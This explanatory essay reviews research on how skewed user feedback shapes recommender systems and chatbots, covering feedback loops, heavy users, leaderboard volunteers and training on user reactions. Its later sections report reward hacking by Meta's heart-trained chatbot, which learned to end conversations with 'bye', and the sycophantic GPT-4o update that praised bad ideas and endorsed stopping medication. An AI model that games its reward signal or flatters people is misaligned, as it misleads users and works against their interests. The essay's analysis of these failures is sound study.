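where $r$ is a viewer's opinion. The ratings match the opinions of all viewers only if $P(\text{rated} \mid r)$, the chance of leaving a rating, is the same for every opinion. A developer who can estimate that chance can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of ratings that people seldom leave, a method called inverse-propensity weighting.

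A recommender system that learns from clicks also influences which data is missing. If an item gets few clicks because the system rarely displays it, training on those clicks does little to make the system display it more.

Platforms can avoid part of this problem by surveying random users about random posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already did so. But surveys produce far less data than clicks, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between these predictions and people's actual answers.

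### Twenty rounds of film recommendations

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated the feedback loop between recommendations and people's reactions to them. They used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. Men made up 72% of the users and supplied 75% of the ratings.

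In each of 20 rounds, the researchers trained a recommender on 80% of the ratings and produced a list of films for every user. Simulated users then picked films from their lists, favoring those near the top. The simulation estimated each rating from the user's usual ratings, the film's average and random noise, and added it to the data for the next round. The researchers repeated the process with three algorithms. One relied on the ratings of similar users, another learned which films each user was likely to choose over others, and the third recommended the most popular films that a user had not yet seen.

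Popular films became more dominant under all three algorithms. Mansoury and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let $\bar P_t$ be the average popularity of the films in the rating data at round $t$, and suppose that recommended films exceed it by $\theta_t$. If users add $K$ new ratings to the existing $|D_t|$, the average becomes

$$\bar P_{t+1} \approx \bar P_t + \frac{K\,\theta_t}{|D_t| + K}$$

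If there are a tenth as many new ratings as old ones, for example, the average rises by one-eleventh of $\theta_t$. It keeps rising as long as the recommended films are more popular than those already in the data. The percentage of films in the catalogue that appeared in at least one person's list also fell.

To see whose tastes the data still represented, the researchers measured how far the mix of genres in each user's record had moved from that user's initial mix, using the same kind of distance that RLHF uses to keep a model near its starting point. The records drifted further in every round, and women's drifted significantly more than men's. Women's records moved closer to the initial mix for the whole population, while men's moved slightly away from it, so the difference between the two groups shrank greatly.

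Mansoury and colleagues think this happened because men had supplied most of the ratings. The system was more likely to recommend films that men had rated, and when women picked them, it recorded those choices as women's preferences. Men's greater activity explains only a little of the imbalance in ratings, because most of the users were men. Giving every user equal weight would have raised women's share of the ratings only from 25% to 28%.

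This drift can happen even if people's tastes stay the same. The simulation changed only the record of users' tastes, but that could still make later recommendations worse. The drift may well be slower on a real service, because real viewers also search for films and hear about them from friends, while the simulated users could add films only from the lists they received.

### Heavy users with unusual tastes

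More activity can also make a person's data more useful to others. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, examined public datasets of location check-ins from Gowalla, business reviews from Yelp and book reviews from Amazon. They called users with above-median activity "power" users and the rest "light" users. They also classed users as "mainstream" or "niche" by whether the average popularity of the items they had chosen was above or below the median.

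| Group | Share of users in the three datasets | Share of interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Light-mainstream | 23–27% | 10–13% |
| Light-niche | 24–27% | 11–13% |
| Power-mainstream | 23–27% | 33–41% |
| Power-niche | 23–26% | 39–45% |

To test whether chance could explain the number of power-niche users, the researchers shuffled the links between users and items while keeping each user's activity and each item's popularity the same. All three real datasets had more power-niche users than the shuffled versions, by over two standard deviations.

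Next they tested how much each group's data helped other people. They trained a model on a random fifth of the users, added a sample of users from one group, and checked whether recall improved for the original fifth. Recall is the share of a person's held-back choices that the model placed among its top recommendations. Adding power-niche users raised overall recall the most in all three datasets. For people with niche tastes, these users were the most helpful group on Gowalla and Yelp and the second most helpful on Amazon.

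Some of this advantage comes from quantity, since a power-niche user supplies roughly three to four times as many interactions as a light-niche user. But power-mainstream users supply nearly as many, and their data improved overall recall less. One likely reason is that a long record of little-known items shows which of them appeal to the same person, while the system has already learned from other users most of what a record of bestsellers could add.

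The researchers then designed a weighting method called PAIR. It modifies a standard training objective that teaches a recommender to score items a user has chosen above items the user has not. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{u} d_u^{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[d_i^{-\beta}\,\ln \sigma\big(\hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uj}\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is a user, $i$ is an item the user interacted with, and $j$ is one the user did not. The predicted scores are $\hat y_{ui}$ and $\hat y_{uj}$, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The user has made $d_u$ interactions, and $d_i$ people have interacted with item $i$. Raising $\beta$ gives rare items more weight, and $\alpha$ controls how much a user's activity counts. For the Facebook users with 1,500 and 15 interactions, $\alpha = 1$ would give the more active user 100 times the weight of the other.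 With $\alpha = 0.5$ the ratio falls to 10, and with $\alpha = 0$ they have equal weight.

The researchers tried two recommendation models on each dataset. Matrix factorisation, the textbook method, represents each user and item by a list of numbers, and LightGCN is a deeper model. Compared with weighting every user equally, PAIR raised recall and reduced the bias towards popular items in five of the six tests. Recall improved by an average of 20.1% with matrix factorisation but only 1.2% with LightGCN.

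Mainstream users could benefit too. The paper doesn't report their recall separately, but they make up half of all users, so it can be calculated from the overall and niche figures. On Yelp with LightGCN, recall rose slightly for both groups, from about 6.1% to 6.3% for mainstream users and from 6.3% to 6.6% for niche users.

The bigger gains with matrix factorisation are limited evidence about heavy users, because PAIR also gives more weight to rare items. On Gowalla, PAIR's selected setting was $\alpha = 0$, so the whole improvement came from the item weighting. In three of the six tests, weighting items alone matched or beat PAIR's recall. The experiment that added one group at a time is therefore better evidence for the value of power-niche users. Still, in four of the six tests, the selected setting gave heavy users more weight than light users, though less than in proportion to their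 activity.

High activity alone does not make someone's data harmful. A person who reviews 1,500 obscure novels can help others with similar tastes find books they would otherwise miss, while an account that reacts to 1,500 partisan posts may push those posts towards people who don't want them. A flat limit on activity would reduce the influence of both.

### What people click and what they say they want

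Recall measures how well a recommender predicts what people will do, but they may still be unhappy with what it shows them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap between behavior and satisfaction on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

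People rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated the political tweets it chose lower (by 0.18). The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Giving light users more weight would not remove this mismatch, because it was between what a person does and what the same person wants on reflection.

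Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's selection, but mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with more posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

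A good argument for engagement ranking is that it brings people back. In experiments that Cunningham and colleagues describe, mostly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months in 2020. These feeds also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook, partly because the normal ranking used measures of quality as well as engagement. Dropping engagement data could therefore make a feed worse.

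Early engagement can be a poor guide to later use, even for a company that cares only about how much people use its service. Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

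Different kinds of engagement also reflect people's values to different degrees. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those that X's ranking amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

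People's likes and reposts generally matched their stated values. Their replies matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If replies had that weight and every other action counted as a like, replies would count about twice as much as all the other actions combined. Epstein and colleagues therefore suggest that arguing with a post may bring people more posts they disagree with. They have not yet tested this directly, and their data on individual behaviour came from just 961 actions by 149 people.

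## Who gives feedback to chatbots, and how do they differ from other users?

A video service can learn from its viewers' clicks, but a conversation produces no rating, so most chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each answer. People seldom press them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. They randomly sampled 372 people who had made more than ten requests, which was about the median. These developers sent around 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 replies, or 0.6%.

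A survey of ChatGPT users seems to contradict this. In *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024), 84% of 526 respondents said they had given feedback through ChatGPT's interface, most often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of people. Someone who has pressed a button once in six months counts fully in the second figure and hardly at all in the first. If every reply had the same 0.56% chance of receiving a rating, the probability that a person had left at least one after $n$ messages would be

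$$1-(1-0.0056)^n$$

If every message were equally likely to be rated, a developer would have a 42% chance of leaving at least one rating after 97 messages, the average for Google's developers over the nine weeks, and an 84% chance after about 330. Real ratings are more concentrated. The 200 ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers, roughly a third, left any.

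The other reason for the gap is who answered the survey. Cooper and Zafiroglu wanted to study people who give feedback, so they advertised on forums for ChatGPT users and AI developers, then recruited more people through Prolific, a paid survey site, after a screening questionnaire that asked about feedback. They acknowledge that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general. Over three quarters of respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had gone beyond trying out AI or data science tools before they used ChatGPT. More than half of those who used the thumbs buttons said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, whereas only 2% of conversations in Google's logs contained a rating. The respondents may have been unusually keen to give feedback, or they may have overestimated how often they pressed the buttons.

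Even in this enthusiastic group, daily users were more likely than others to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people with previous experience with AI tools were more likely to write a comment. Both associations were weak, but frequent users also have more answers to rate.

### Why people ignore the buttons

Nam and colleagues say the rate is low because people in the middle of a task see little reason to stop and give feedback. Poorly designed feedback tools probably make this worse. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, researchers from the International Computer Science Institute and eBay inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found feedback tools in 32 of them. They then asked 24 eBay employees to evaluate some of these tools and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

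Some products displayed feedback buttons only when the user hovered over an answer or opened a menu. Others accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone. Forms offered categories such as "overactive refusal" and "UI bug", which mean little to most people outside a software company. Many didn't explain how users would benefit from giving feedback, and some of the 13 users doubted that anyone would read what they wrote.

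Thumbs can also miss serious problems. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a harmful answer or a technical fault, some looked for a way to report it instead of using the thumbs, which they thought were only for voting. Many also had trouble imagining when they would report a privacy or copyright problem, and doubted they could recognise one. These participants were very different from the ChatGPT survey's respondents. They were 36 to 70 years old, and five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year.

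The researchers didn't measure response rates, so they could identify likely reasons why users don't give feedback but not how much each one matters. Cooper and Zafiroglu provide some support for one of these reasons. Among 78 respondents who had never used ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason, given by 35%, was not knowing about them. Hard-to-find buttons probably skew feedback towards frequent users, who have more chances to notice them.

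### Feedback in the next message

Developers can also look for feedback in what people type after a chatbot replies. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of these follow-up messages. They found approval or, more often, annoyance in about 8% of all messages, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model's labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of the cases checked.

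In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a broader definition of feedback. They counted rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback on the previous answer. They read 34 conversations from WildChat, a public log of chats with OpenAI's models, and found feedback in the second message of 30 of them. From the fifth message onwards, 85 of 86 messages contained feedback.

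This method captures people who never click a feedback button, but it misses those who read one answer and leave, satisfied or not, because they send no follow-up to classify. A third of the conversations at Google contained only one message from the developer. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten messages, compared with four for neutral ones, so much of this feedback comes from people who keep trying when something goes wrong.

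Praise is rarer and can mislead developers. Liu and colleagues also examined chats from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models. Many of the requests that led to praise there were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward some answers to such requests.

### Heavy and light users of Copilot

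If heavy users leave more feedback, it matters how they differ from other users. A random sample would contain few heavy users, because most people use a chatbot on only a few days. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) therefore selected users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot by the number of days they had used it between April and September 2024. They took about 250 people for each number of days from 1 to 49, plus a group who had used it on 50 days or more. The sample contained 11,905 people and 812,650 conversations, all from the English-language interface. They excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most people in the sample would be new to it.

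People who used Copilot on more days had more conversations per day, sent more messages per conversation and wrote longer sentences. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model label the purpose and subject of every conversation. The table compares light users (active on 1 to 10 days) with heavy users (26 days or more) on some of these subjects. The last column covers light users in WildChat.

| Share of conversations about | Light Copilot users | Heavy Copilot users | Light WildChat users |
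|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Feedback in proportion to use would therefore tell Microsoft more about code and less about holidays than feedback that counted each person once.

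The people who became heavy users already behaved differently from light users at the start. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal periods and compared the first with the last. Sentences became 6–10% more complex, measured by length, the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%, and the number of distinct purposes and subjects fell by 10–30%. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes. If heavy users had picked up their habits with practice, light users would come to resemble them, and training on heavy users' feedback would prepare the system for what everyone will eventually want.

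The study doesn't establish why. One plausible reason is that some people, such as those who write code or reports for a living, have more complicated requests from the first day and more reason to come back.

Across all Copilot users, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations over the six months, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced most of this change to newcomers, who behaved differently from people who had joined earlier. Heavy users' feedback may therefore be a fair guide to what a service's future users will want, even though its current light users are unlikely to change much.

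Heavy users also seemed to get more done. The labelling model marked their tasks complete more often, by 19 percentage points for summaries and 15 for translation or conversion. This is the weakest part of the study, because two people who judged a sample of conversations agreed on only 62% of them (Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Many conversations that the model marked incomplete had no definite task, such as one where the user typed only "Hi". Heavy users may simply have made clearer requests. That would still matter for training, because a judgement is easier to learn from when the request makes clear what a good answer should do.

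### Why WildChat resembles heavy users

Most companies keep their chat logs private, so outside researchers often rely on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, to users who agreed to let them publish their conversations. Other researchers have used WildChat to train models and to build tests of how well models serve real users.

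Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones. They compared the groups' conversations using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups have the same mix of conversations. For subjects, WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from light Copilot users and 0.19 from heavy ones. For purposes, such as looking up a fact or writing a text, it was 0.34 from light users and 0.26 from heavy ones.

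The difference between WildChat and Copilot users doesn't come from a few very active people. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 network addresses that were extremely active or appeared to belong to shared networks, and the remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each. Even WildChat's light users asked about programming nearly three times as often as light Copilot users, and about creative writing six times as often. Counting every WildChat user equally would therefore leave much of the difference. The likely cause is that WildChat was hosted on Hugging Face, which attracts people who already know a lot about AI.

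WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their network address, so it can count one person with a laptop and a phone as two users, or a household as one. This makes the division into light and heavy users unreliable, but it doesn't affect the overall mix of conversations. WildChat also contains automated requests that repeat the same template thousands of times. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded conversations from September 2024 onwards to avoid the worst of these, and found that removing the remaining templates made little difference to the trends.

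Both datasets come from 2024 or earlier, and people who started using chatbots later may behave differently. Hicke and Tomlinson also compared what people used chatbots for, not who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Their results show whose needs are overrepresented in logs of ordinary use. The claim that heavy users also leave more ratings depends on the weaker evidence from the ChatGPT survey and on simple arithmetic.

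### Emotional conversations

Some uses of chatbots are concentrated in a small group even among heavy users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to look for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. It followed people who, on at least one day in late 2024, had been among the 1,000 most active users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature. About 6,000 of them spoke mainly English. For most signs, the majority of these users almost never displayed them. The signs appeared regularly in the tenth of users who displayed them most, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

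These figures describe differences among very heavy voice users, so they don't show how concentrated emotional use is across ChatGPT. Voice conversations also triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text did. Still, the heavy users showed more signs of emotional use than a random sample of voice users. In a survey, they also reported slightly more distress when the model's voice or personality changed, which would give them more reason to object to an update.

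Public posts are less concentrated among a few people. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found 2,253 posts by 2,052 people about using it for emotional support or therapy, and 2,926 posts by 2,665 people about attachment or companionship. Each topic averaged about 1.1 posts per person, so the posts can't have come mainly from a few prolific posters. Only 446 people had posted about both topics.

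These findings are compatible because someone who talks to ChatGPT about their feelings every evening adds hundreds of conversations to OpenAI's logs but may write about it on Reddit only once. Around 4,300 people posted about at least one of the two topics, only about 5% of those who posted. Reddit is also a skewed sample, since its users tend to be young, male and well educated.

People who are emotionally attached to a chatbot can be much more visible in complaints than in ordinary use. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts that expressed frustration with a model version, objected to the removal of the older GPT-4o or reported lost conversations. At least 30% of them involved emotional support or attachment. In a study of ChatGPT use, Chatterji and colleagues found that about 2% of messages concerned companionship or emotional matters.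 The two percentages measure different things, but a company that learned mainly from complaints would hear far more from this group than one that learned from a random sample of messages. That might be appropriate if these users have more to lose from a change.

### Volunteers on model leaderboards

Public leaderboards rely on people who visit a website to compare models. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one, declares a tie or chooses "both are bad", and only then learns which models they were. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into a ranking, with one score per model rather than per answer.

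Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed the site's public voting log from May 2023 to August 2024. The log contains about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four each. But in the 1.26 million votes they studied most closely, the most active 1% of identifiers supplied 22% of the votes. These identifiers come from network addresses, so they have the same weakness as WildChat's.

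The log records the language of each prompt, which was English for 57% of the votes in the main analysis, but not the voter's age, occupation or country. Chen and colleagues describe the voters as self-selected members of the public who are interested in comparing AI. That interest may make them more attentive judges than people who just want an answer, but their prompts can also differ from other people's, as the attempts to get around safety rules suggest.

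These volunteers' judgements can influence models that many other people use. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third between them. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on what the volunteers ask and prefer therefore works well for pleasing similar volunteers, but a gain on ArenaHard alone can't show whether the model has become more useful to anyone else.

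A company can also use the votes without training on them, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one voters like best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say this experience prompted the study.

When two models are nearly tied, very few votes can decide which comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched 57,477 votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough. In both, one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such upsets matter a lot because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a vote's pull on a score is the difference between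 the result and the predicted probability. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss has a downward pull of 0.95, while a win has an upward pull of only 0.05.

Huang and colleagues looked for the most influential votes, so removing two random ones would almost certainly change nothing. The result also doesn't show that volunteers are especially unreliable, because rankings without volunteer votes were fragile too. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games was enough to change the top team, and removing 9 of 49,938 votes by a language model on Chatbot Arena prompts changed the leader. The most robust ranking came from MT-bench, a test in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Expertise may have helped, but MT-bench also had better questions and only six models to rank.

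### Voters' rising standards

Volunteers can also change as they gain experience. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used only votes on pairs of models whose versions had stayed the same. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, a large increase given that the average share was 17.1%. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, that share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

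Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and $r$ the lowest quality that the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers if

$$\max(q_a,q_b) < r$$

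and otherwise picks the better one. A rise in $r$ produces more rejections, but it doesn't change which answer is better.

Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month even when Chen and colleagues followed the same identifiers over time, so new voters don't explain all of the increase. Voters who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. The increase remained after the researchers allowed for harder prompts and changes to the website, and leaving out the most active 1% of voters barely reduced it.

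The most likely explanation is that people got used to better models. The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often as before. The votes can't show whether people expected more or had become better at spotting mistakes. If they were spotting more mistakes, experienced volunteers would be better stand-ins for other users than beginners. If they expected more, their votes would partly reflect how many new models they had tried, and someone who uses one chatbot occasionally might be happy with an answer these voters reject.

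Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also judgements of whether an answer is good enough, so a developer who combines several years of them may be mixing different standards. Chen and colleagues corrected for this on Chatbot Arena. For each of 18 models, they used votes that didn't involve that model to estimate the monthly change in rejections, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without the correction, 17 of the 18 models would have appeared to be getting worse, although none had changed.

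## How do models change when they are trained on users' reactions?

Meta, OpenAI and the coding-tool maker Cursor have each trained models on their users' reactions and described the results. Reactions cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people who use the product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities.

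### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues work at Meta, whose chatbot lets users press and hold an answer to attach a heart. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Hearts are most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one as they end a pleasant conversation.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted who would come back. When a person's rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting with a machine may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

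The researchers then trained a reward model on a million answers, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10% of the set. The model takes up to ten turns of conversation as input and predicts the probability that the latest answer will get a heart. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, so a wrong answer got the same label as a perfect answer to a user who never gives hearts.

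Unlike a standard reward model, this one was not trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so it could have learned which requests attract hearts instead of which answers do. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons and kept one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs.

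On new conversations, the heart model scored answers with hearts above answers without them about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues therefore combined it with two reward models based on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

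Researchers trained three versions of Llama 3, Meta's language model, that differed only in how much users' heart reactions counted in training. In a live test, they randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness / safety / hearts | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
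| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1,280 (+28%) |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's Bradley-Terry score for helpfulness was 0.25 points below the baseline's, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%. Han and colleagues describe these losses as 16% and 4%, but those percentages aren't meaningful because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores have meaning. Both the losses and the gain of 280 hearts per million prompts are small.

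The increase in "bye" was a case of reward hacking. People leave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on hearts therefore rewarded cutting conversations short, and the model learned to end them. Both heart-trained versions finished their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

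The answers also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat or companionship, where people already tended to leave them. But the same model answers people who want help with a spreadsheet, and they may not like the new tone. Han and colleagues don't report how many people left hearts, so we can't tell how much of this influence came from a small group.

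The smaller gain is also less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues assigned users at random but analysed prompts as if they were independent, although one person may send many prompts and leave several hearts. If each person sends $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between one prompt and another from the same person, the variance of the result grows by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

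The 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if this factor exceeded 1.17, which would happen with ten prompts per person and a correlation of 0.02. The 28% gain would remain significant up to a factor of almost nine.

Han and colleagues' main remedy was to give hearts less weight. They saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version, although it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. For future work, they suggest optimising for hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, which would use annotators' judgement to decide when users' hearts should count.

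Users' reactions can also influence a model without serving as its reward. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system at Meta that predicts how a change to a chatbot will affect engagement. Meta used it to choose among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and to adjust the model's standing instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model whose developers tested every update on randomly assigned users and judged success by two measures. "Breadth" is based on whether a person engages on a given day, so nobody counts more than once a day. "Depth" averages the total engagement of those who engage at all, so a few very heavy users can raise it a lot.

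### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, users reported that the model praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

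OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. An April 2025 update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

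A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If thumbs have weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer's overall lead is

$$(1-w) - 2w = 1-3w$$

At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.1 points higher than the other answer, and at 0.4 it scores 0.2 points lower. With a penalty strength of 0.2 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model would give the candid answer 62% of the time at a weight of 0.3 and 27% of the time at 0.4. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

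OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good but did not measure sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In live tests of several candidate versions, users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel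 to discuss the problem.

The episode shows a fault in the signal, but it does not show that a few users caused it, because OpenAI has not published who clicked the thumbs or how unevenly the clicks were distributed. The live tests are some evidence that they didn't, since users in those tests also preferred HH. If most people like flattery in the moment, weighting every user equally would not have prevented the problem.

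The people who did notice it were the expert testers and, after the release, the vocal users who complained at once. Neither group was typical of users overall. In this case, the judgment of a few attentive people was a better guide to what would serve users than the totals from the live tests.

According to the newsletter Interconnects, sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, and the effect of this choice is understudied. The explanation is plausible because someone who has just described their own business plan has a personal reason to reward praise that an annotator reading the same exchange lacks.

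Withdrawing HH did not solve the whole problem, because the March version that OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story published in To Vima, describes another way users' preferences had entered GPT-4o. According to people involved in the model's training, researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own queries, then trained updates on their choices. Removing the extra thumbs signal would therefore still have left a great deal of user feedback in the model.

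### OpenAI's use of feedback since then

OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when user tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to let interested users try some updates early. These volunteers might notice more than a random sample would, but they may want different things from ChatGPT than other users do.

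In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that by August 2025 it had "changed how we use feedback", but it doesn't explain how. More than 90 physicians had also helped it write rubrics for assessing long conversations. The post describes people returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had done well on daily return, so that measure can't distinguish a useful assistant from a flattering one.

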